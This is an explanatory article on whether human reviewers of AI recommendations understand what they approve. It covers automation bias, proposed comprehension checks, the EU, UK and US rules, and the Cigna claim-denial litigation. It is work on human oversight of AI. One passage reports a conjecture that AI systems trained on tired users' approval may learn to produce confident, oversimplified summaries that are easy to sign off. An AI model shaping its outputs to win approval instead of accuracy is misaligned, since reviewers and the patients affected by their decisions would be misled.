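# Comprehension checks for human reviewers of AI outputs

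## What is a comprehension check on a human reviewer, and why propose one?

A comprehension check is a task that a human reviewer must complete to give evidence that they understood the AI system's work they are approving. The task may be a question about one step of the system's reasoning, a quiz, a written explanation, a search for a deliberately planted mistake, or an oral examination. Researchers in human-computer interaction and AI safety have proposed these checks because organisations that use AI to draft decisions, documents or code usually rely on a person to approve the result, and nobody can tell from the approval alone what that person did before giving it.

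### A denial in five steps

Take a health insurer whose AI system reads requests for treatment and recommends a decision. (The case is invented, and so is the rule in it.) A doctor has asked the insurer to pay for a steroid injection into a patient's spine. The system recommends a denial and gives its grounds:

1. The doctor requests a spinal injection for pain that runs down the leg.
2. The insurer's policy covers the injection only after six weeks of physiotherapy.
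3. The patient's file shows four weeks of physiotherapy.
4. None of the policy's exceptions applies.
5. The request therefore fails the policy, and the insurer should deny it.

A claims officer's screen shows a recommendation to deny a claim, a folded panel with the five steps of reasoning behind it, and an "Approve" button. She can press the button after reading only the word "deny". She can also read all five steps and still miss that step 3 counts the sessions at only one clinic. The patient changed clinics, and a scanned letter in the file records three more weeks of sessions. Each step follows from the ones before it, but the conclusion is wrong because the session count is wrong. The insurer's system records her name, the time and "approved" in both cases.

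The claims officer is the *reviewer*, the person who must approve what the AI system produces before the organisation uses it. In other settings, the reviewer may be a programmer, a clinician, an auditor or an AI researcher. The *output* is what the system delivers for use, here the denial. The five steps are its *displayed reasoning*, the steps, plan or justification that the system shows with the output, which may differ from the process that produced it. Her click is a *sign-off*, a recorded approval with no evidence of what she did. *Engagement* is observable work on the material, such as answering a question about step 3 or marking an error in it. *Comprehension* is the ability to explain the reasoning, say what it depends on and recognise when it fails. A claims officer with comprehension could say that this denial depends on the number of weeks, and that records from another clinic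 could overturn it. *Overreliance* is accepting a wrong output, as she would if she accepted this denial.

Some reviews do seem to amount to little more than a sign-off. ProPublica reported in 2023, from internal documents of the American insurer Cigna, that the company's doctors had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. An algorithm flagged mismatches between a diagnosis and the procedures Cigna accepted for it, and former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening a patient file. Cigna called that description incorrect and the reporting biased. The case shows how little review a signature can involve, but since the algorithm only matched codes against a list, we can't tell from it whether the doctors would have followed an argument if the software had given them one.

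The question has since come up in public insurance. In January 2026 Medicare, the American federal scheme that mainly covers older people, began a pilot in six states in which private companies may use AI to help review requests for treatment. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that a human clinician must review every denial. The companies' pay depends on requests that did not end in a paid claim, though they lose the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. How well the clinician's review protects patients therefore depends largely on what counts as a review.

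### Five things a record can show

Records of a review can support claims of very different strength. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| What the record shows | Evidence in the denial case | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Presence: the reviewer was there | Her login and her sign-off | Whether she looked at anything except the button |
| Access: she opened the material | A log entry for the unfolded panel and the opened file | Whether she read either |
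| Engagement: she worked on it | Her answer to "How many weeks of physiotherapy does the file show?" | Whether she copied the number from step 3 |
| Comprehension: she understood it | Her own account of what the denial depends on and what would overturn it | Whether she would notice a wrong count in a file that looks normal |
| Fault detection: she could find a fault in it | Her discovery of a wrong count that someone had planted in a similar file | Whether she would find another kind of fault, or the same one on a worse day |

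Each level needs its own evidence. A year of logins does not add up to one explanation, however complete the log.

The levels also don't build on one another as neatly as the table suggests. A reviewer can spot a wrong date of birth without understanding any of the argument, and one who understands every step may miss the letter from the second clinic because nothing on the screen points to it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, on the overseer's ability to identify them, and on whether the available interventions work. A missed fault may therefore reflect a problem with the screen or the file more than with the reviewer. Gaube, Langer and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people carry the responsibility but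 lack the means to prevent harm.

### Why attention falls when the system is usually right

Research on automation gives reasons to doubt that reviewers normally read what they approve. If they did, there would be little need for comprehension checks. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic source, is a short paper about industrial plants and flight decks, where machines ran the process and people watched. Experiments on vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Bainbridge added that operators will not monitor equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. The traditional remedy was to make the operator keep a log, but she pointed out that people can "write down numbers without noticing what they are", so in the table's terms a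 log is at best evidence of engagement.

The other difficulty she described affects reviewers who do pay attention. The plant has a computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than the operator, so the operator cannot check each one as it happens and can only judge whether it looks acceptable. She argued that if operators must follow the details, the computer has to decide by methods and at a pace they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. Displayed reasoning is a weaker answer to that demand than she had in mind, since the steps on the screen may not be the steps that led to the output.

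Psychologists call the tendency to rely on the machine *automation bias*. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The term covers two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the claims officer never looks for a second clinic. In a commission error, a person follows the system's advice when they should not, as the officer would if she approved the denial with the clinic's letter open in front of her.

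*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* gives an idea of the size of the effect. It reports an experiment in which software warned participants of errors in their drug prescriptions. Correct support cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give a warning, participants missed 28.7% more errors than in a control condition without the software. The software therefore did harm when it was wrong, and those are the cases an organisation keeps a human reviewer for.

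Making the system less reliable would not fully restore reviewers' attention. In one experiment cited in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people caught more of an automated aid's failures when it failed more often, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that clinicians are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and at the end of a shift. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and the person's accountability.

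An employer can change that last factor. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that independent auditors examine AI researchers orally on their AI-assisted work. They cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less bias. One reason for urgency is their finding that, in leading open-source AI projects, human review comments per line of code have fallen as the volume of code has grown.

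Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which take many steps on their own and occasionally pause for permission. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" and put much of the blame on design. The person who grants permission is usually the user who wants the job finished. An agent produces plans, actions and intermediate results faster than anyone can meaningfully review them, and requests for approval come so often that people stop looking closely. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as trusting an agent's plan to predict what it will do or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Meanwhile, they don't use the skills they would need to judge the work.

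Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate systems on signals of user approval. If those users are tired, training may reward the confident summaries and simplified plans that tired people find easy to approve.

This is a position paper, and its evidence is uneven. It relies on other people's studies, some of them early, and on programmers' accounts of their own boredom, and the loop is a conjecture. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a long plan is running. This explains why the job is harder, but it is weaker evidence that people could not learn it. Still, if even half of the argument holds, telling people to pay more attention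 will not help much, because the workflow itself wears down their attention.

### How much understanding is enough?

If a claims officer redid the AI system's work on every file, the insurer would have no use for the system. At the other extreme, the officer could sign off on files without checking them. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, try to define a minimum between these extremes, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. It is the least task-relevant understanding that a person in a given role must retain, while working with AI, for their oversight to remain meaningful and for it to be fair to hold them accountable. A person below the threshold can still approve the system's outputs but can no longer govern them. Lin and colleagues expect the failure to come suddenly, because the system ordinarily compensates for what the person no longer understands, and the gap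 matters only when something unusual happens and the person can't work out which assumption failed.

They divide the understanding into three capacities and hold that strength in one cannot make up for the lack of another.

- *Verification* is the ability to try to prove the output wrong, by looking for unsupported steps or for contradictions that fluent wording hides. The claims officer compares step 3 with the file.
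- *Reconstruction* is the ability to rebuild the structure of the reasoning, with its assumptions and dependencies, without an automated summary. With the panel folded, she can work out what the policy requires and which facts would settle the matter.
- *Boundary awareness* is the ability to see that a case should not go ahead. If pages are missing from the file, she passes it to someone else instead of approving.

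(The paper's abstract gives another trio: verification capacity, "comprehension-preserving interaction" and institutional scaffolds. The latter two are things that designers and employers provide. For deciding what to ask a reviewer, the three capacities are the more useful list.)

Lin and colleagues state that the threshold does not require full reconstruction of the reasoning, even though they call one of the capacities reconstruction. Their examples mostly resolve this apparent conflict. A programmer need not memorise syntax, but must be able to reason about what has to stay true while the program runs, how it can fail and what its architecture is for. A doctor need not be able to make the diagnosis without AI, but must be able to draw up the candidate diagnoses, notice contradictions and know when to escalate. They want people to keep the ability to govern a task after handing it over,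 which requires less than the ability to perform it. But elsewhere they write that oversight depends on a person's being able to replicate the system's reasoning when the system is unavailable or wrong, which comes close to requiring full reconstruction.

The proposal calls for periodic, low-burden checks of whether people remain above the comprehension threshold. The checks exclude live AI assistance because a reviewer who explains a decision with the system's help may only be repeating the system's explanation. Suggested checks include having programmers diagnose a deliberately inserted bug and having clinicians review a patient chart with planted errors. When a check reveals decline, the institution should give people time to practise or change how they work with the system. If people in the role cannot meet the threshold at all, the institution should redesign the interaction, narrow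 the role or move the responsibility to people who can handle it.

The threshold concerns whether a reviewer can still rebuild an answer, while automation bias concerns how a person behaves at the moment of decision. A reviewer can be properly sceptical this week and still lose that ability over years of reading finished answers, or defer too readily today and keep it. A question about today's file will not detect the gradual loss, and a yearly skill test cannot establish that anyone read the file.

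Lin and colleagues give no value for the threshold, no pass mark and no interval between checks, and they leave the question of what kinds of understanding count to future research. Their graph of human understanding falling below the threshold illustrates the idea and isn't based on data, and they report no experiment that tests for a sudden collapse. An insurer that wanted to adopt the threshold would have to write the questions itself and decide what happens to a claims officer who fails them. Bodkin and colleagues similarly complain that the paper offers a general principle but no audit process with the power to stop work.

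### Making reviewers think, and proving that they did

Some checks are meant to make the reviewer think, and others to prove that she did. A design can work well for one purpose and badly for the other.

Suppose the claims officer cannot approve the denial until she answers the question "what assumption does this approval rest on?" Mitchell and colleagues list that question among their "reasoning probes". It is a *cognitive forcing function*, an interface step that makes the user think about the material before going on. She may pause, see that the denial depends entirely on the count of weeks, open the file and find the letter. The question has then helped her review the case, even if the software discards her answer. But if she types "policy criteria not met" for the fortieth time that day, the software stores a neat answer that she gave without thinking. Lin and colleagues call this ritualisation,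 and they expect it wherever an employer rewards speed.

*Planted errors* are known mistakes put into review material to see whether the reviewer finds them. Missing one is direct evidence that a reviewer's judgement has slipped, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that her employer respond with a break, a change of task or retraining. But if she doesn't know about the planted errors, they do nothing to make her read the other files more carefully. The same is true of software that tracks how long each review takes without telling her. Mitchell and colleagues add that such tracking is workplace surveillance and is subject to Goodhart's law, by which a measure loses its value once people aim at it. A reviewer who knows she is being timed can leave the page open while she does something else.

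A few designs serve both purposes. In one, which Mitchell and colleagues call pre-commitment, the reviewer records her own decision before she sees the system's recommendation. This protects her from anchoring, the pull of the first answer a person sees, and leaves a record for later audit. A claims officer who had written "cover it, seven weeks documented" would have proved that she read the file, and would have had a reason to contest the denial when it appeared. But she would also have done the whole review by hand, which is the work the insurer bought the system to save. Her note would be evidence that she understood the patient's case, but not that she had followed the system's five steps, because she wrote it before she saw them.

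## Do laws and professional standards require reviewers to understand what they approve?

Laws that call for a human reviewer differ considerably in what they require, so whether an insurer's claims officer must do more than click "approve" depends first on the law. Some laws require a system that people can understand, some require a competent reviewer, and others require that the reviewer actually review the output. A smaller group, mostly professional standards, concerns evidence that the review took place. An organisation can meet one of these requirements and fail another. For example, a well-trained officer with a clear interface may still approve a denial without reading it.

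### Systems people can understand, and people fit to oversee them

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it, as the insurer does. Article 14 (European Commission edition of July 2026) requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The provider must supply the system so that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate," to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

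The word "enabled" matters because a provider that supplies a clear manual, a readable screen and a stop button has given the claims officer the means to understand the system, whether or not she uses them. The requirement also mainly concerns understanding the system rather than individual decisions. She could know that the system tends to miscount physiotherapy sessions and still not have followed the five steps of the denial in front of her. The clause on interpreting the output correctly comes closer to the individual case, but it too describes what the design must make possible.

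*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) reads the Act more strictly, taking effective oversight to include ensuring that overseers properly understand the system's capacities and limitations. Even then, somebody would have to decide how much understanding is enough, and Bodkin and colleagues observe that Article 14 leaves this "not well specified".

Article 26, in the European Commission's text, sets out the insurer's own duties. A deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and must support them. The claims officer can have all of these before she opens a file. Deployers may organise their own resources to carry out the oversight measures that the provider has specified. They must keep the system's automatically generated logs, for at least six months in most cases, but the article does not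 say that those logs must show what the reviewer did. As a result, teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a guide from the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association.

The Act does require a specific check in one area, the remote identification of people by their faces or other biometric data. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive the second person for policing, migration, border control and asylum. This second check of the result is valuable, but it doesn't require either person to understand how the system arrived at the match, since both can simply compare a photograph with a face and agree.

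None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because the AI Omnibus postponed them. The National Law Review reports that this amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery and lifts.

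### A real act of review

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing", with some exceptions, where the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. A decision is not solely automated if a person takes a real part in it, so the reviewer's involvement determines whether the restriction applies. The article doesn't require the reviewer to do anything. Companies therefore have a reason to add a reviewer but an equally good reason to keep her from slowing the process down, and regulators have had to specify what kind of involvement counts.

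Britain has now written part of the answer into statute. Since February 2026 its version of the GDPR has treated a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new wording in March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, the person involved should:

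- review the decision at a point where the review can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's "logic, outputs, limitations, and risks";
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

A reviewer should check every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. The guidance says that human involvement "must" come before the organisation applies a decision, but only that the organisation "should" keep a record of how the reviewer was involved.

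The ICO has already applied this test to employers. Most of those it spoke to about automated recruitment tools believed that the tools only supported their hiring managers' decisions, but *Meaningful human involvement*, part of the ICO's report on recruitment, found that many of the decisions were solely automated in practice. Its case study describes a tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score and can open every candidate's answers, but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before clicking to reject them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated despite the manager's training and access. One hiring round can therefore include both human decisions about the greens and solely automated decisions about the reds.

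This is a stricter test than Article 26 because it depends on what the manager did with each candidate. But the problem in the case study was that the manager barely looked. If the manager had read every red candidate's answers and then agreed with the score without being able to explain it, we could not tell from the case study whether that would count. It might not, given the training criterion, though a certificate from a training course could well satisfy that criterion.

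An older statement by the ICO expects more evidence that reviewers have assessed what they approve. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) summarises the regulator's advice that monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed" its outputs. Their decisions may then count as solely automated. A comprehension check would be one way for reviewers who routinely agree to provide that evidence.

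A company that fails the test may still be able to treat the decision as automated, subject to certain restrictions, if it applies the safeguards in the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards* (2026). It would have to explain the decision to the person affected, hear their side, let them contest it, and provide a human review on request. The reviewer needs to be suitably qualified and have access to all the relevant data, and the company should record how they carried out the review. For an insurer with far more files than reviewers, a few proper reviews on request may protect patients better than thousands of nominal ones, provided patients know they can ask.

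California's privacy regulations have a similar structure. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, so a business falls outside them if its reviewer is sufficiently involved. The test, as quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), requires the reviewer to "know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision" and to "review and analyze" that output. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* adds that she must weigh the output with other information and have the authority to make or change the decision based on her analysis. This test comes closer to requiring comprehension than Article 14 does, because the reviewer must be able to interpret the output and must also use that ability on the output at hand. If a claims officer reads "deny", checks that the form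 is complete and clicks, she has reviewed the output, but it would be hard to say that she analysed the denial. The quoted test does not mention a quiz, an explanation or any other proof that the analysis happened.

Colorado's privacy law partly avoids this problem. As Manatt notes, it also covers automated processing that a human reviews or takes part in, so adding a reviewer does not entirely exempt a system.

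Arizona's *House Bill 2175* (2025), effective after 30 June 2026, applies when a health insurer wants to refuse a claim, or advance approval of a treatment, on grounds of medical necessity. The insurer's medical director must first "individually review the denial". In that review, the director must "exercise independent medical judgment" and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". If the physiotherapy rule in the running example is about medical necessity, an Arizona claims officer could not refuse the claim herself.

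An earlier version of the bill would have prohibited the use of AI to deny such requests, according to an Arizona House of Representatives summary. The enacted text does not mention AI, so its ban on relying solely on another source covers advice from a colleague as well as from a program. The word "individually" seems to rule out the batch signing that former Cigna employees described to ProPublica. "Solely" is a weaker restriction, because a director who glances at the chart has relied on something besides the recommendation. Exercising independent judgement, like writing down a decision before the recommendation appears, is not evidence that the director understood the software's reasoning.

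The Arizona act does not mention records either. Knight says in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, produced for a company that sells software to health plans, that the law requires an insurer to be able to show who decided, what information was available and why the outcome followed. The act contains no such duty, though this would be sensible practice. According to a bill summary by the Arizona Legislature (2025), state law already required the medical director to sign a written denial explaining why the insurer had refused the treatment.

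### Evidence that the review took place

Financial auditors have dealt with signatures of this kind for much longer. A management review control is a manager's check of figures for mistakes, for example by comparing each month's results with the budget. When outside auditors examine a company's internal controls, they must test whether these reviews work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors in the United States, found that auditors often did not do this adequately. The PCAOB's *Observations From 2010 Inspections of Domestic Annually Inspected Firms* (2012) lists failure to sufficiently test the "design and operating effectiveness" of management review controls among the deficiencies. Testing these controls was also a main topic of a PCAOB staff alert (2013), issued after inspectors had frequently cited significant deficiencies over three years.

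"Design" here means whether the review could catch a serious error if the manager did it properly, and "operating effectiveness" means whether she did. A signature is poor evidence of either. To judge the review, an auditor needs to know what the manager compared, how large a difference would have made her ask questions, and what she did about the differences she found. If the claims officer were likewise asked what she compared with the file, and what mismatch would have stopped her from approving the denial, her answers would reveal a good deal about whether she had understood it. But the standard only requires the outside auditor to look for such evidence in a company's controls. It does not require the reviewer herself to pass a test. The standard has also proved hard to meet, and the profession's own body, the Center for Audit Quality, was still looking for remedies in its *Perspectives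 on Management Review Controls* (2020).

A legal commentary on Mondaq applies the auditors' distinctions to AI. It separates the stated control ("a person reviews every output") from the mechanism that makes the review possible, such as time, information and the freedom to refuse, and from the evidence that the mechanism operated.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the standard's audits establish whether management processes exist but do not address what staff understand.

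Bank supervisors in the United States developed a more demanding idea, called *effective challenge*. Their 2011 guidance on the models that banks use to price loans or estimate losses defined it as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and assumptions and get it changed. These people need competence, some independence from the model's developers and enough standing for the bank to act on what they find. They must understand the model, but effective challenge does not require loan officers to understand the individual results they act on.

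The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank supervisor, replaced that guidance in 2026. The OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI from the new guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the new guidance also states that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. A bank that uses a language model to draft its credit decisions can still organise an effective challenge, but the new guidance does not recommend one for such systems.

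### Three hundred approvals a day

A reviewer at the insurer who approved 300 recommendations in an eight-hour day without breaks would have 96 seconds for each. The system would store her signature and the time of each approval. Knight describes something similar as routine at large health plans, where reviewers concentrate on the complex cases, check the others for irregularities and approve the batch, and the system records a name and a timestamp. The source has software to sell, but this account fits the Cigna reports. For comparison, the table assumes that every rule applies to her work.

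| Rule | What her record contributes | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Nothing, since the duty concerns the system's design | That the system enables her to understand, interpret and override it |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Possibly part of the required logs, if the system generates it automatically | Her competence, training, authority and support |
| UK GDPR, with the ICO's draft guidance | A named person acted, perhaps before the decision took effect | How she was involved in each case, and whether she weighed the data |
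| California's human-involvement test | A named person approved the output | That she could interpret the output, analysed it and could have changed the decision |
| Arizona's HB 2175 | A signature, if she is the medical director | Individual review and independent medical judgement |
| Audit of a review control | The approval step took place | That the review would have caught a wrong recommendation |

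The record might satisfy the duty to keep logs, and a signature requirement where one exists. It does not satisfy any of the rules on the quality of the review, but it doesn't prove that she broke them either. 96 seconds may be enough for a duplicate invoice, and a reviewer who knows the policy well can settle an easy file quickly. But under the ICO's 2019 approach, an insurer whose reviewer agreed with the system in all 300 cases would need better evidence than the signatures.

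No rule examined here requires a reviewer to demonstrate that she understood the reasoning behind an output before she approves it. California's test comes closest in what it requires of the reviewer. The ICO's 2019 advice comes closest in calling for proof, but only proof that she assessed the output. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published assurance regime for the most advanced AI that requires demonstrated understanding before work can continue.

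Lawmakers require proof of knowledge in other fields. Bodkin and colleagues cite regulations that certify knowledge and people for nuclear operators, pharmaceutical manufacturing and financial statements. They add that those rules cover engineered systems whose principles are well understood, whereas a modern AI system's behaviour can't be read from its code. This objection is strongest for the model's internal workings. A claims officer can explain why seven weeks of physiotherapy would overturn a denial without knowing how neural networks work, and an examiner could already test her on that.

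### Should the law prescribe the check?

There is a reasonable case for leaving the method to each organisation. The OCC's bulletin notes that practices which work for one bank may be wrong for another with different risks. Reviews also differ, and a question that suits a physiotherapy denial would be useless for a change to a program. Mondaq's commentary adds that evidence should be proportionate to risk, since an email that AI helped to write does not need a court file. Detailed expectations can also cause problems. Orrick reports that the 2011 bank guidance led to heavy spending on periodic validation and documentation, and that industry feedback and the OCC itself indicated that it was being applied more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. A statute that required a quiz for every approval could easily lead organisations to set quizzes that every reviewer passes.

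Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, is the best-known critic of laws that vaguely require "meaningful" human review. He argued in Slate in 2021 that if nominal human involvement is enough to take a decision out of Article 22's "solely automated" category, companies will add a nominal human, whose presence will make a faulty system look legitimate. Requiring "meaningful" review doesn't solve this, he argued, because nobody has defined the word and because people who do have discretion often use it badly. He cites police in London who overestimated the credibility of a live facial recognition system and deferred to wrong matches. Having the authority to overrule a system is also not the same as reviewing its output, although a 2020 Washington State law on facial recognition defined meaningful human review in terms of that authority.

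His last objection is that a duty of human oversight can move responsibility from the people who designed a system to the worker with the least control over it. When a self-driving Uber car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, most of the blame fell on the operator in the car, although investigators found that the car had failed to stop because Uber's engineers had tuned it to respond less to unidentified objects.

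British law has since answered part of the first objection. The ICO's treatment of the glanced-at candidates shows that the regulator does not count a click as review. The objection about ability is harder to meet by redrafting a definition, because a reviewer can satisfy every criterion in the ICO's list in her first month and be worse at reviewing a year later. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that policymakers may "confuse human presence with human judgment". He reports from his own research that people who had come to rely on a system built for quick answers were less able to notice even obvious errors when it went wrong.

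Comprehension checks could make the problem of blame worse. Suppose the claims officer passes a quiz on the denial, and the missing letter from the second clinic then comes to light. The insurer could use her quiz result against her as evidence that she understood the case, even though its own software never showed her the letter. A law that required such checks would need to hold the insurer responsible for the design of the screen and the time it allowed her, as well as for her score.

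The two positions can be partly reconciled, because a law can specify what an organisation must prove without specifying how. Green wants governments to test oversight arrangements before writing them into policy, and to monitor how overseers behave as part of AI audits. Spatola wants agencies to test whether users can still detect a system's failures after repeated exposure to it. Under such a law, a regulator would require the insurer to show that its reviewers catch wrong denials under their normal workload, and the insurer could choose planted errors, written explanations or another method. The regulator would still have to decide how many missed errors are too many, and small insurers might struggle to pay for the tests.

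## What do sign-offs, reading times and override rates show?

Review software stores the reviewer's approval, and it may also store how long she kept the page open, how far she scrolled, which files she opened, what she changed and how often she disagreed with the system. These records are the obvious evidence for an organisation that has to show its reviews are real, because collecting them takes none of the reviewer's time. But they are much better evidence that something did not happen than that it did. For example, if an insurer's log has no entry for a scanned letter, the claims officer did not read the letter in that software, but an entry would show only that she opened it.

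| Record | What it can rule out | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | That the output went ahead without anyone's sign-off | That she looked at anything except the button |
| Time on page | A full reading, if the time is too short for one | That she was reading, or even at her desk |
| Scrolling | A full reading, if she never reached the last steps | That she read what passed across the screen |
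| Files opened | A comparison with a file that she never opened | That she found the line that mattered |
| Comments | That she ignored the case entirely, if she wrote about its details | That she understood the steps she did not mention |
| Edits | That she passed the output on unchanged | That the change mattered, or that she checked the rest |
| Override rate | Good error detection, if the rate is far below the system's known error rate | Which of her overrides were right |

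The middle column relies on the log being complete. The software does not record when an officer reads a printed copy or discusses the case with a colleague.

### Twenty seconds for 1,200 words

A claims officer who reads 240 words a minute needs 5 minutes to read a system's 1,200-word justification for a denial. If she approves the denial after 20 seconds, she has had time to read about 80 words. Even someone who reads twice as fast would need two and a half minutes for the full text. She therefore can't have read the whole justification, provided that the 20 seconds include all her visits to the page and she hasn't seen the text elsewhere.

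A short reading time does not rule out a competent check. If 1,000 of the 1,200 words are policy wording that the officer knows by heart, she needs only 50 seconds to read the rest. An officer who knows that these denials usually depend on the number of weeks might go straight to that number and find the mistake before a slower colleague has reached step 3.

An approval after six minutes is harder to interpret. The reviewer had time to read everything, but she may have spent part of that time on something else, such as a phone call. Even if she read every word, the log cannot show whether she followed the argument.

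The same arithmetic applies to a whole day. The reviewer who approves 300 recommendations in eight hours would need 25 hours to read 300 justifications of this length. She could read at most 96 of them in full, whatever times the log gives for individual cases. Her employer could calculate this limit before setting her workload.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

According to ProPublica's figures, Cigna's doctors spent a total of about 100 hours on 300,000 denials. They could have rushed through most of them and studied a few. But if a proper look at a patient's file takes five minutes, 100 hours was enough for only 1,200 files, or 0.4% of the denials, with no time left for the others. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". According to an internal spreadsheet, one medical director issued 121,000 denials in the first two months of 2022.

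These records do not show how many of the denials were wrong, because a fast refusal can be correct if the claim falls outside the policy. Cigna told ProPublica that it created the process, known as PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the reviews do not deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. Speed is still a serious problem if the insurer has promised that a doctor will make the decision, and the lawsuits concern that promise.

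Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. They allege that their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary, and that PxDx made the decision instead. In its motion to dismiss, Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

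The judge narrowed the case in March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the claims of three of the six plaintiffs had not gone through PxDx. A Cigna medical officer had stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient. No such letter existed for these three plaintiffs, and they offered no evidence to the contrary. Activity records are most useful for ruling something out, as the court did here with the missing letters.

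The other three plaintiffs could continue their claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. According to Mondaq's summary, the court rejected Cigna's argument that it had discretion to use an algorithm because the plan terms required a "medical director" to decide medical necessity. The judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them.

Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that on 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of 3 million members. In a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, the two sides had proposed that Cigna oppose the request by 11 January 2027 and the plaintiffs reply by 15 March. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut. How Cigna's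 doctors reviewed these claims is still disputed, and no trial has settled it.

### Why an override rate needs an error rate

The override rate is the share of outputs that a reviewer rejects or changes. Suppose the claims officer sees 1,000 recommendations and overrides 20, a rate of 2%. She may have caught every error if the system was wrong in 20 cases, but she let at least 80 through if it was wrong in 100, and the log would be the same either way.

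The relationship can be written as:

override rate = (e × d) + ((1 − e) × f)

Here *e* is the system's error rate, *d* is the share of wrong outputs that she overrides, and *f* is the share of correct outputs she overrides. The log gives only the left-hand side. Even if *e* is known, *d* and *f* remain unknown. With 20 errors and 20 overrides, she may have overridden all 20 wrong outputs, or overridden 20 correct ones and approved every error.

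A high override rate is no more reassuring. If she overrides 300 of the 1,000 recommendations and the system was wrong in only 50, at least 250 of her overrides were mistakes. Someone who saw only her 30% override rate might think she was an unusually independent reviewer.

Comparing officers' override rates helps a little. If the insurer assigns similar files at random and one officer overrides 1% while another overrides 12%, at least one of them is making a lot of mistakes, but the rates don't show which one. To find out, somebody has to decide a sample of both approved and overridden cases again without seeing the officers' decisions.

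Appeals produce a second decision without extra work for the reviewer, but the people who appeal are not a random sample, and nobody appeals against a payment that the insurer should have refused. One Cigna document estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. ProPublica later reported on a congressional letter to Cigna that cited a reversal rate of about 80% for a different kind of denial, the refusal of requests for advance approval. The letter sensibly treated the figure as worrying only if it was "at all illustrative" of Cigna's commercial plans.

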